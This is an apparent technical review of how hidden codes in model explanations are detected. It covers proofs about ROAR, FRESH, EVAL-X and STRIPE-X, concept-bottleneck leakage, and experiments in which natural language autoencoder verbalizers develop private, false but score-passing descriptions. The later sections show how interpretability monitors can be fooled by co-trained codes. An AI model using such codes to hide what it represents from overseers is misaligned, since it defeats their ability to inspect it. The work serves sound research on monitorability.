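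## Proofs about which scores can detect a hidden code

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a score meant to detect whether an explainer uses a code. With a *weak detector*, only non-encoding explanations can reach the best possible score. A *strong detector* ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. Every strong detector is also a weak detector, because if an encoding explanation reached the best possible score, no non-encoding explanation could rank above it.

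The weak standard helps someone who can search all possible explanations for the one with the best score. But users usually want short explanations, and a short explanation often cannot reach the best score. The weak standard doesn't determine which of two imperfect explanations will rank higher.

Puli and colleagues applied these standards to three published scores, ROAR, FRESH and EVAL-X. Their test case is the three-bit example, in which *c* decides whether the label follows *a* or *b*. The encoding explainer shows *a* or *b* but never *c*.

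### ROAR

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to compare methods that rank pixels by importance. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with an average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy indicates a better ranking, since a good ranking should put the pixels that carry the label at the top.

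The retraining takes a lot of computation, but Hooker and colleagues show why it matters. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on the altered images still reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, not from missing information.

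In the three-bit example, ROAR removes *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. When *c* is 1, the new network receives *b* and *c*, but the label depends only on *a*, so the best forecast is 50%. The same happens when *c* is 0. The explainer that hides *c* therefore gets the best possible ROAR score, tied with an explainer that also shows *c*, so ROAR fails even the weak standard.

This proof concerns an explanation that leaves out a control-flow feature. ROAR does detect cruder codes. For example, it gives the one-word code for reviews a poor score because the remaining words still predict the label.

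ROAR removes the features that the explainer selected and trains a new network on what remains. Jethani and colleagues instead describe the new network as training on the selected features, and they object that it can learn the explainer's code. Their description matches KAR (Keep And Retrain), a variant that Hooker and colleagues describe in an appendix. The objection is correct for KAR, where learning the code raises the explainer's score. In ROAR as published, a network that reads the label from the pattern of missing pixels becomes more accurate, which lowers the explainer's score.

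Puli and colleagues' proof covers the published ROAR but not KAR, which fails the weak standard on the same example. A network trained on the visible features can infer *c* from which feature is visible. Its forecasts are as good as those from all three bits, so the encoding explainer again ties for the best score.

The difference matters because some researchers want to return to keeping the top-ranked features. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) argues that ROAR underrates good explanations. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence for another class. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels first, so the negatively scored ones stay in the image, and a retrained network can use them to recognise the object. The paper proposes keeping the top-ranked pixels and briefly fine-tuning the existing network. One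 version fine-tunes only the last layer and can run about 100 times faster than keeping the same pixels and fully retraining.

Fine-tuning one layer probably leaves less room to learn a code, but it doesn't rule one out. Cai and colleagues tested methods that compute importance from gradients, not selectors trained on a score, so their results don't show whether such a selector could still learn a code. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another fault in ROAR, a persistent bias related to how blurry an importance map is.

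### FRESH

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Pinter and colleagues introduced FRESH, a method for building a text classifier that comes with explanations. A first classifier trains on full texts, and its attention weights or gradients give each word an importance score. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, between 10% and 30% of the text in the main experiments. A separate classifier then trains on these words alone, and its performance measures how much the words reveal about the label. On film reviews, a classifier given 30% of each text reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives) of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text.

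Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as a test of the words that an explanation leaves out, like ROAR but with the selected words deleted instead of masked. The FRESH method that Jain and colleagues published does the reverse and tests the selected words. Puli and colleagues' proof about FRESH therefore covers a deletion version of ROAR, not the published method.

The conclusion still holds for the published method, but for a different reason. In the three-bit example, the extractor passes on a single digit with nothing to indicate whether it is *a* or *b*. The label equals that digit 90% of the time either way. A classifier trained on these digits learns to predict that the label matches the digit with probability 0.90. No forecast from the complete input could do better, so the explainer that hides *c* again gets the top score.

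Deleting the unselected words blocks some hidden codes, because the classifier no longer receives the positions of the selected words. A code based on the position of a black pixel would fail, since all black pixels are identical apart from their positions. But a code in which "the" stands for a negative review and a full stop for a positive one would still work, because the classifier can distinguish the two without their positions.

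FRESH also has an advantage that the scoring argument does not cover. The extractor is fixed before the final classifier starts training, so the two cannot develop a code together. However, FRESH can use a classifier's attention weights to choose words, and Puli and colleagues showed with a small attention model that such weights can encode the answer without any joint training. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not readily explain why the extractor selected a particular rationale.

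### EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X so that the model doing the scoring has no chance to learn a code. Their evaluator trains on masks chosen by coin flips:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mathcal{B}(0.5)}\big[\log q_{\mathrm{eval}}(y\mid m(x,r);\eta)\big]$$

Here η stands for the evaluator's weights, and *r* is a random mask that shows each feature with probability one half. The expression resembles the prediction term of the joint objective, except that the selector does not influence the mask. A random mask carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. If training succeeds fully, the evaluator gives the true probability $q(y\mid x_v)$ for every subset *v* of the features. An explainer's EVAL-X score is the average log-probability that this evaluator gives to the right label when it receives the explainer's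 selections.

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector. Showing the complete input gives the best possible score, and any other explainer falls short of it by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,q(y\mid x_v)\big),\qquad v=e(x),$$

where *e(x)* is the subset that the explainer selects. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are equal. An explainer can therefore reach the best score only if the visible values alone support the same forecast as the complete input. Its choice of features depends on nothing but the input, so the choice cannot add any information, and the explanation does not encode.

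The guarantee no longer holds when the explainer may show only one feature. The encoding explainer then scores −0.441 nats, as the naive reader did in the three-bit example. Puli and colleagues compare it with an explainer that always shows *c*, which scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. This is a weak comparison, because *c* alone reveals nothing about the label. But the encoding explainer also scores higher than one that always shows *a*, which scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611. They prove that no one-feature explanation scores higher than the encoding one.

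Like the naive reader, the evaluator forecasts a probability of only 0.70 but is right 90% of the time. Under EVAL-X, those extra correct forecasts raise the explainer's score even though *c*, which made them possible, stays hidden.

The table gives the average log-probabilities, in nats, for four explainers, assuming every network learns the exact probabilities. Retraining on the remaining features corresponds to ROAR, and retraining on the visible ones corresponds to KAR and to FRESH as published.

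| Features shown | Retrained on the rest (lower is better) | Retrained on what is visible (higher is better) | EVAL-X (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, with *a* or *b* | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| *a* or *b*, never *c* | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.441 |
| always *a* | −0.509 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| always *c* | −0.509 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Only EVAL-X gives the top two rows different scores, and a penalty for each visible feature can reverse their order. With a penalty of λ, the explainer that includes *c* scores −0.325 − 2λ and the one that hides it scores −0.441 − λ, so hiding *c* scores higher when λ exceeds 0.116.

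The theorem also depends on scoring by log-probability. Jethani and colleagues report EVAL-X results as accuracy and AUROC, which measures how reliably the forecasts rank positive cases above negative ones. Neither measure changes if a forecast moves from 0.70 to 0.90 and the ranking stays the same. In the three-bit example, the evaluator's guesses are 90% accurate whether or not the explainer shows *c*. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations likewise tied with the best explanation on both measures.

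Another assumption is that the evaluator's probabilities are correct. Puli and colleagues construct a case with two bits that determine the label and two features that are pure noise. Suppose a flawed evaluator is certain that the label is 1 when it receives only the first noise feature, and certain that the label is 0 when it receives only the second. An explainer can then get a perfect score by showing the first noise feature when the label is 1 and the second when the label is 0.

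Such errors are most likely on masks that are rare in training. In an image of 784 pixels, coin-flip masks show about 392 pixels and almost never just one, so the evaluator has to extrapolate when an explainer shows a single pixel. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but nobody can train a model for every subset when there are many features.

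### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues built STRIPE-X to meet the strong standard. It starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for the information in the explainer's choice, which they measure as

$$\phi(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\,I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a).$$

Here $E_v$ is the indicator from their definition of encoding, so φ is the average amount that the explainer's choice reveals about the label beyond the visible values. It is zero exactly when the explainer does not encode. In the three-bit example it is 0.102 nats. The full score is

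$$\text{STRIPE-X}_{\alpha}(e)=\text{EVAL-X}(e)-\alpha\,\phi(e).$$

The weight α has to be fairly large. With α = 1, the encoding explainer scores −0.543 and still beats the one that always shows *a*. It scores below that explainer once α exceeds about 1.7, and below the one that always shows *c* once α exceeds about 2.5. Puli and colleagues used α = 20 in all their experiments, which would give the encoding explainer a score of about −2.48.

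The general proof uses two bounds on the EVAL-X score. A non-encoding explanation receives no penalty, and its EVAL-X score is at least −*H(y)*, the score of a forecast that ignores the input. An encoding explanation's EVAL-X score is at most −*H(y|x)*, the score of a forecast that uses the complete input. The difference between these bounds is the information that the input provides about the label. An encoding explanation whose penalty exceeds this difference ranks below every non-encoding one. In the three-bit example the difference is 0.368 nats, so any α above 3.6 guarantees this ranking.

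Puli and colleagues' theorem is that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some α puts them in the right order. The α needed depends on the pair and grows as the hidden information shrinks, so a fixed value such as 20 doesn't cover every explainer. For a balanced yes-or-no label that the input fully determines, α = 20 is certain to work only if φ is above about 0.035 nats.

An explainer can stay below that level by encoding rarely, or by spreading its code over many equivalent selections. Suppose the data contained a hundred copies of *a* and a hundred of *b*, and the encoding explainer used an unrelated feature to decide which copy to show. Its choice between *a* and *b* would still reveal *c*, but it would choose any particular copy only once in 200 inputs, so φ would fall to about 0.0006 nats. With α = 20 it would score about −0.45, well above an explainer that always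 shows the same copy of *a*. Neighbouring pixels in an image are often near-copies of each other, so this weakness may matter in practice.

To estimate φ, Puli and colleagues use the fact that mutual information is symmetric. If the choice reveals something about the label, the label also reveals something about the choice:

$$\phi(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(y\mid x_v=a)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(E_v\mid x_v=a,y)\,\big\|\,q(E_v\mid x_v=a)\big)$$

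They train a classifier to predict, from the visible values, whether the explainer would have chosen those features. During training, the classifier sometimes receives the label and sometimes a blank. If the label changes the classifier's predictions, the explainer is encoding information about the label in its choice of features. In the three-bit example, when only *a* is visible and equals 1, the chance that the explainer chose *a* is 50%. Learning that the label is 1 raises this to 64%, and learning that it is 0 lowers it to 17%. Averaging the divergences between these two predictions and the original 50%, weighted by how likely each label is, gives the 0.102 nats.

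The EVAL-X evaluator works for every explainer on the same data, but the classifier of choices has to be retrained for each one. One could avoid this retraining by building a good generative model to fill in the hidden features. One would then sample complete inputs that agree with the visible values, run the explainer on each, and count how often it makes the same choice.

Puli and colleagues needed little computing time for their experiments. The simulations took about 10 minutes on an ordinary processor, and a test on small images took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics chip. A test on explanations written by a language model took under two hours, but they estimated the score only on the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of 10,000 synthetic reviews. An explainer that rarely makes the same selection twice would give the classifier very few examples of each.

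Estimation errors are a bigger concern because α multiplies them. An error of 0.01 nats in φ changes the score by 0.2 when α is 20. For a non-encoding explainer, the true φ is zero and the estimate cannot be negative, so any error lowers its score.

Even with perfect estimates, some users might not want a strong detector, because it must rank an explainer that always shows an irrelevant feature above one that shows the right evidence but hides why it is relevant. That ranking makes sense if the main danger is an explanation that looks complete but isn't, as in the chest-pain example. It makes less sense for a user who only wants a useful clue.

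### Relabelling the words of a text explanation

Puli and colleagues leave extending their standards to free text for future work. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a different kind of result, namely that a reconstruction score cannot establish that the autoencoder's words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

Swapping two words can make a verbalizer's text false without changing its reconstruction score. Suppose a verbalizer correctly writes "the model will refuse" for some activations and "the model will agree" for others. We then swap "refuse" and "agree" in everything it writes, and have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. An activation that precedes a refusal now produces the text "the model will agree", which the reconstructor changes back to "the model will refuse". Its estimate of the activation is the same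 as before, so if the pair explained 70% of the variance before the swap, it still does. But a person who believes the text will now expect the model to agree when it is about to refuse.

The general proof allows any relabelling σ that turns each possible text into a different one and that can be undone. Writing AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the relabelled pair computes

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV})=\mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}.$$

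Because the relabelling and its reversal cancel out, any score that depends only on the round trip from activation to text and back is the same for the two pairs.

A companion proposition shows that reading the relabelled text at face value gives the same results as reading the original text with the words misunderstood in the corresponding way. In the example, the reader does exactly as badly as someone who reads the honest text but thinks "refuse" means "agree". Denamganaï concludes that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a reader can tell true claims from false ones.

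Changing a claim to see whether the reconstruction changes would not expose this swap either, because changing "agree" to "refuse" in the relabelled text moves the reconstruction exactly as far as changing "refuse" to "agree" did in the honest text. A reconstructor not trained with the verbalizer could expose the swap, since it would take "agree" in its ordinary sense and estimate the wrong activation. The proposition doesn't cover that test because that reconstructor does not undo the relabelling.

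The proof shows that a misleading pair with the same score exists, but not that training would find it. The result for selectors is stronger in this respect. A relabelled autoencoder only ties with the honest one, but a selector's one-word code can score higher than an honest explanation, so training can favour the code.

Training also begins far from most relabellings. In the autoencoders that Anthropic described, the warm start teaches both parts to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. If only the verbalizer began to swap "refuse" and "agree", the reconstructor would misread it and the score would fall. Both would have to change together, so the mutual dependence that can trap a selector in a bad choice may here help words keep their ordinary meanings. The KL penalty on unusual writing adds some protection against garbled text, but probably little against a swap between two equally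 natural words. A private code probably has more room to develop where the warm-start summaries gave no guidance, because the two parts have no established wording to change.

Denamganaï says that the propositions do not settle whether reconstruction and readability tend to rise together in autoencoders that training actually produces. Denamganaï also tested two released autoencoders and found evidence of private conventions in only one.

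## Experiments where the right explanation is known in advance

The proofs show which explanations would score best, but not which ones training produces. Researchers can find out by building a dataset and writing the rule that generates its labels. They then know which inputs matter in each case and can count how often an explainer leaves one out or includes something irrelevant. With real reviews or X-rays, someone first has to judge what a correct explanation would be.

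### A switch among eleven features

Jethani and colleagues trained selectors on three synthetic datasets, S1, S2 and S3. Every input consists of eleven independent random numbers. The eleventh is a control-flow feature, or switch, whose sign decides which of two formulas sets the probability of the label. Across the datasets there are three formulas, which use features 1–2, 3–6 and 7–10. S1 switches between the first and second formulas, S2 between the first and third, and S3 between the second and third. The right explanation therefore always contains the switch and the two or four features in the active formula.

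They tested L2X, INVASE and their own method, REAL-X. REAL-X's predictor trains on random masks, as the EVAL-X evaluator does. A control method, BASE-X, uses the same penalty and gradient estimates as REAL-X but trains both networks jointly. For each method, they kept the setting that predicted the label most accurately. Each cell gives the percentages for S1, S2 and S3, in order.

| Method | Inputs where it showed the switch | Prediction accuracy | Selected features that were irrelevant |
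|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3 / 31.2 / 61.5 | 67.1 / 70.5 / 76.7 | 22.0 / 20.2 / 19.0 |
| INVASE | 41.1 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 71.3 / 71.4 / 80.6 | 1.3 / 3.1 / 1.1 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 | 71.0 / 71.2 / 80.6 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.1 |
| REAL-X | 100 / 100 / 100 | 70.1 / 71.5 / 79.6 | 10.7 / 6.3 / 2.6 |

INVASE left the switch out of its explanations for more than half of the inputs. Its accuracy was still within about one point of REAL-X's on every dataset, and slightly higher on S1 and S3, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the omission. BASE-X left out the switch even more often than INVASE, so REAL-X's better result comes from how its predictor is trained, not from its optimiser.

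The joint methods mostly omitted the switch without resorting to an arbitrary code. On S3 the right explanation always has five features, the switch and the four in the active formula. The published rates imply that INVASE showed over 98% of those four. REAL-X always showed the switch but only about 92% of the other four. Training evidently stopped well short of the best solution, because a pure code would have scored higher than INVASE's explanations under the joint objective. Such a code could use the 67 masks that show at most two of the eleven features to stand for 67 different probabilities, while INVASE showed more than four features per input and was penalized for each.

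That also helps explain why the joint methods showed the switch at all, when in theory their best solution never does. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's selections of the switch to incomplete optimisation. L2X has no penalty per feature, so it loses nothing by showing the switch when it has a spare place. Tuning set L2X to select four features on S1 and S2, which leaves a spare place only when the two-feature formula is active. On S3 it selected five, which always leaves a spare place, and it showed the switch about twice as often. If L2X had filled the spare place at random, it would have shown the switch only about one time in seven, so the switch's value probably helped the predictor while the masks did not yet reliably indicate which formula was active.

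L2X's fixed number of selections also explains some of its irrelevant ones, since it had to select four features even when only three mattered. REAL-X selected irrelevant features less often than L2X but more often than INVASE and BASE-X, and on S1 its rate was eight times INVASE's. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring its predictor to work on random masks. REAL-X's lower penalty per selected feature may also have contributed, since a lower penalty allows more irrelevant selections. Tuning for accuracy set it at 0.05 on S1 and S2, compared with 0.2 and 0.15 for INVASE.

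Counting also gives a much clearer result here than re-scoring. On S1, INVASE had an AUROC of 0.803 and REAL-X had 0.782, each with its own predictor. EVAL-X reversed the order, giving INVASE 0.740 and REAL-X 0.774. Separate models trained for each of the 2,048 feature subsets gave 0.767 and 0.798. This is the same order as EVAL-X gave, but EVAL-X's error of 0.02 to 0.03 is almost as large as the difference between the two methods. On S3 the EVAL-X scores were almost the same, 0.868 and 0.873, although one method showed the switch on 38% of inputs and the other on all of them.

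### Concept scores that reveal more than the concept

A simpler check with concept bottleneck models is to choose concepts that carry no information about the label, so that any accuracy above chance must come from something else. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that training the concept network first does not prevent extra information from leaking through. The 2021 comparison of single-concept models suggested that it would, because the extra information appeared under joint training but not under sequential training.

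One experiment used a set of MNIST digits with every four and five removed, and defined two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer to both is "no" for every image, so the correct answers can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. The concept network was trained first, without the odd-or-even labels. A label network that received only the concept network's two scores still classified 69% of the test digits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

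The scores contain more information than "no" because they vary with how much an image resembles a four or a five. This resemblance follows the main way the images differ, which alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Training did not reward the concept network for passing this information on. The label network could use it because the scores are continuous and it trained on them. A selector's code, by contrast, arises only if the selector makes its choices depend on the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also reports leakage from uninformative concepts, and even from empty ones, when the label network receives soft scores.

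Mahinpei and colleagues also ran a test with three mutually exclusive concepts whose true values predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The concept network picked the right concept for only 87% of the test cases, yet a label network trained on its raw scores reached 95.9% accuracy. When they changed the output function so that all scores lay between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts and labels were the same both times, so a bottleneck model's accuracy is a poor measure of how well its concepts explain the label.

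Joint training rewards the concept network for adding information beyond the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a bottleneck model to predict whether at least two of three independent random numbers were positive, using only two concepts, "the first number is positive" and "the second number is positive". The two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise, it depends on the third number. The best possible AUROC from the true values of the two concepts is 0.875, and an ordinary network given those values reached that score. The jointly trained model reached 0.999.

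Both concept scores still looked accurate, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for their own concepts. But each also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75, while a score with no information about that sign would give 0.5. When a spare, unlabelled output was added, it did not reliably take over the missing concept, and the two named scores continued to carry information about it. Even with all three concepts labelled, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUROC above 0.6.

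Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why the joint loss favours leakage. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts cannot distinguish them. But the concept network can score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, and the label network can then tell them apart by comparing the scores. If a network without leakage gives both concepts 0.97 and a leaking one lowers one score to 0.95, the concept loss rises by ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.02 nats, while the label loss can fall from ln 2, about 0.69 nats, to almost zero. The weight on the concept loss would have to exceed 33 for this leakage to increase the joint loss, and a smaller difference between the scores would require an even higher weight.

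The leak also interferes with corrections. If the user sets "fur" to 1, the model loses the comparison it relied on, and its accuracy can fall even though the correction was right.

Independent training prevents the label network from learning what small differences between scores mean, and hard concepts also remove those differences from its input when the model is in use. Havasi and colleagues conclude that hard models resist leakage but predict less well, because they cannot make up for missing concepts and because the usual concept network predicts each concept separately and ignores correlations between them.

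Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues compares soft and hard values. They divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random planes in pixel space and used the side of each plane on which an image fell as a concept. With one concept, true hard values predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 56% accuracy, and soft scores with 59%. With 100 concepts, the accuracies were 78% and 92%. Mahinpei and colleagues take the 78% as a sign that hard concepts can leak too, but the reader gets the same yes-or-no values as the label network, so nothing is hidden. The problem is that a long list of meaningless facts can identify an image without explaining anything about it.

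Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a direct measure of the hidden part:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here *c* is the true concepts and *ĉ* is the model's scores. The measure is how much information the scores add about the label beyond the true concepts. It has a similar form to the penalty in STRIPE-X, which measures what a selector's choice reveals beyond the visible values. In the example with three numbers, the two true concepts leave half a bit of uncertainty about the label on average. The jointly trained scores remove nearly all of it, so the leak is close to half a bit.

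Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial concept scores containing a known amount of extra information. They estimated each entropy with a classifier and repeated the test at 30 levels of leakage, for datasets of 500 to 10,000 examples. In nearly all configurations, the estimated leakage fell as the true leakage fell. A few estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier. The measure is therefore better at ranking models by leakage than at estimating the amount. It also behaved as expected in a preliminary test on jointly trained models with soft scores.

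*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model needs some leakage to be accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete, as real lists nearly always are. On a collection of bird photographs, independently trained models lost more accuracy than the others as concepts were removed from the list. The paper adds that corrections can still help a model with leakage if it is trained for them, and that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list.

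The point about accuracy is well supported, but the point about explanation seems too strong for a model whose label network receives only yes-or-no concepts. Its predictions will be worse, but they are determined entirely by values the user can inspect. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user of a leaking model cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning from the concept scores. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants accurate predictions that respond to corrections, but it is still a defect for someone who wants to learn why the model gave its answer.

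### Private codes in template stories

A concept score leaks information through small differences between numbers, but a natural language autoencoder can pass information only through words. Denamganaï's relabelling proof doesn't settle whether training would make those words false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this with stories generated from a template, so that a program could check every claim in a description.

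Each story has five slots, for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, and each slot takes one word from a list of 8 to 20. Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 such stories and read their activations at a fixed point in the text, after the name, place and object. The activity and ending come later and are chosen at random, so the activation cannot contain them. A second scenario, set in a marketplace, used different slots, two templates and a reading point that varied.

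Dingeto first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on complete story descriptions, using supervised learning. Dingeto then alternated between fitting the reconstructor and training the verbalizer on its own descriptions that gave the best reconstructions. The resulting pairs scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

Dingeto counted a claim as *grounded* if replacing one word with another from the same list lowered the score by more than a threshold. A *private code* is wording that is grounded but false, and that only the co-trained reconstructor relies on. In one example, the story has Mia in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's description, which scored 0.94, placed her at a market with a mirror and said she later painted and found a shell.

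| Slot | True word | Word in the description | Fall in score when replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, not grounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | false, grounded |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | false, not grounded |

The score depended on three false claims in the description, and the only true claim contributed almost nothing. The word that affected the score most, "paint", describes an activity that the model had not yet read about. It cannot be a mistaken report of something in the activation, so the reconstructor must have learned to connect it with some other property. The description has plenty of room for such a code, since its place, object and activity slots allow 1,152 combinations of words, compared with 2,880 combinations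 of the name, place and object that the activation might contain.

Private codes appeared in all five standard runs, three with the story scenario and two with the marketplace. On the affected slots, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. This difference is a minimum for the share of claims that were grounded *and* false, since

$$P(\text{grounded and false})\ge P(\text{grounded})-P(\text{true}).$$

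At the upper end, at least 80% of the claims in a slot were false statements that the reconstructor relied on. In one marketplace run, the code used a slot whose true content came after the reading point.

The verbalizer can state a fact wrongly even when the activation contains it. In the marketplace scenario, a simple linear classifier could recover some facts from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Even in the slot that the classifier could read perfectly, the share of true claims varied from 44% to 96% between runs. In every run, 76% to 88% of the claims in that slot were grounded, so the reconstructor depended on the word whether or not it was usually true. When Dingeto trained the underlying language model to keep selected facts easy to read, a method called RECAP, no codes appeared in any of five runs.

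A grounded but false claim could still be a faithful report of the language model's state, if the model had wrongly represented the forest as a market. Dingeto tested this by scoring the same descriptions with an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. If the activation represented a market, that reconstructor should also do worse when "market" is replaced. But with this reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

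True claims remained grounded under the independent reconstructor, so it was able to use the descriptions. Another independent reconstructor, trained on sentences with different wording and slot order, gave results within about 0.05 of these across three runs. This is good evidence that the false words worked as a convention between two networks that had trained together, since a convention built into the template should also have worked with an independent reconstructor.

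The experiment differs greatly from the autoencoders that Anthropic applies to its Claude models. Its language models had eight layers and a vocabulary suited to little besides these stories, and its verbalizer had about half a billion parameters. All the results come from five runs in one study by one author. They show that ordinary training on a reconstruction score can produce private codes, but they can't be used to estimate how common such codes are in larger systems.

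The template may also have encouraged them. Supervised training taught the verbalizer to fill all five slots, including two about events the model had not yet read. The activation could not determine the words in those two slots, so they could acquire another use. A verbalizer that writes open-ended prose can leave out what it has no information about, which may reduce the pressure to develop a code. But it also has far more wordings to choose from, and nobody can check its claims against a list of five true words.

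## Re-scoring explanations with an independent evaluator

For real data such as photographs, X-rays or film reviews, nobody knows the exact rule that determines the label, so researchers can't count how often an explainer omits an essential input. They can still score the explanation with an evaluator that wasn't trained with the explainer. If only the predictor trained with the selector can use the selected inputs, the two probably share a code. When the explanation is text, researchers can also reword it, or change one of its claims, and measure how much the score falls.

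### One pixel for ten digits

Jethani and colleagues trained four selectors on 60,000 MNIST images and tested them on another 10,000. A network given whole images reached 97.8% accuracy. For each method, they used the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping the method's own accuracy within 5% of that figure. They then gave the selected pixels to EVAL-X, which is trained on randomly masked images and so cannot learn a selector's code.

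| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X showed one pixel per image. Its score under EVAL-X is about the same as the score from always answering "1", which is correct for 1,135 of the 10,000 test images. The case against L2X hardly depends on how good the evaluator is. If the pixel were always in the same place and either black or white, it could justify at most two different answers. The two most common digits make up only about 22% of the test set, so most of the 96.0% accuracy must come from which pixel L2X chose.

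The tuning rule contributed to this result because searching for the smallest selection favours selections that work as a code. L2X could have selected up to 200 pixels, so the 11.4% describes its performance when it must give the shortest possible explanation. Its ten-word selections from film reviews did much better when scored by a classifier that had not trained with it.

BASE-X, the control with joint training, lost 36 points. It sometimes showed only a few pixels or none for ones and sevens, so its predictor could identify the digit from a nearly blank image. REAL-X lost 7 points, and its pixels lay along the strokes of the digit or in regions that help distinguish digits.

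### Chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,600 chest X-rays. Of these, 2,776 were labeled as cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the rest were normal. Doctors can diagnose the condition by comparing the widths of the heart and chest, so a useful explanation should show the edges of both. The selectors chose coarse blocks of the image instead of single pixels. A network given whole images classified 78.0% of the 300 test images correctly.

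L2X selected ten blocks and reached 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor, but only 54.0% under EVAL-X, the independent evaluator. BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, and INVASE scored 52.3% under EVAL-X. Guessing would give about 50%, and with 300 test images the sampling error is almost 6 points in either direction, so none of the three is clearly better than guessing. L2X and BASE-X ranked cases slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.581 and 0.595, which suggests that the blocks held a little information about the heart. REAL-X scored higher than the other three, and two radiologists also preferred its selections.

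### Can the evaluator judge so few pixels?

EVAL-X trains on images with about half their pixels visible. A low score for a single pixel could therefore mean that the pixel contains little information, or that the evaluator is inaccurate on images so unlike its training data.

Jethani and colleagues also trained 2,048 separate models on the synthetic data, and REAL-X ranked first on all three synthetic datasets under these models, as it did under EVAL-X. But this data has only eleven features, so each possible mask turns up about five times in every pass through the 10,000 training examples. The problem hardly arises in this case, and there is no equivalent check for the digits or the X-rays.

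According to Jethani and colleagues, INVASE optimised poorly on the digit images and selected much the same pixels for each one. A selection that never changes can't carry a code, so a good evaluator should do as well with it as INVASE's own predictor. But INVASE's predictor got 93.1% right and EVAL-X got 50.3%. Either the small differences between INVASE's selections gave its predictor a lot of information, or EVAL-X predicts poorly from that set of pixels. An evaluator trained on random masks of about the same size would help to decide between these explanations. Until then, the drops in accuracy for INVASE and BASE-X are weaker evidence of a code than the drop for L2X.

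### A method trained on its own test

REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only one of the four methods that optimises nearly the same quantity as the test measures. Its predictor trains on the same objective as EVAL-X, and its selector learns to choose features that let that predictor perform well.

Even so, its own predictor scored 93.8% and EVAL-X 86.7% on the same selections. Both networks estimate the probability of each digit from the visible pixels, so with perfect training they would agree. The selector probably found pixels on which its own predictor happened to be right, partly because of errors that EVAL-X does not share. Separating the predictor's training from the selector's stops the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still exploit the predictor's mistakes. In a second appendix, Jethani and colleagues trained the predictor to completion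 before the selector on the synthetic data, and the AUROC under EVAL-X changed by no more than 0.004.

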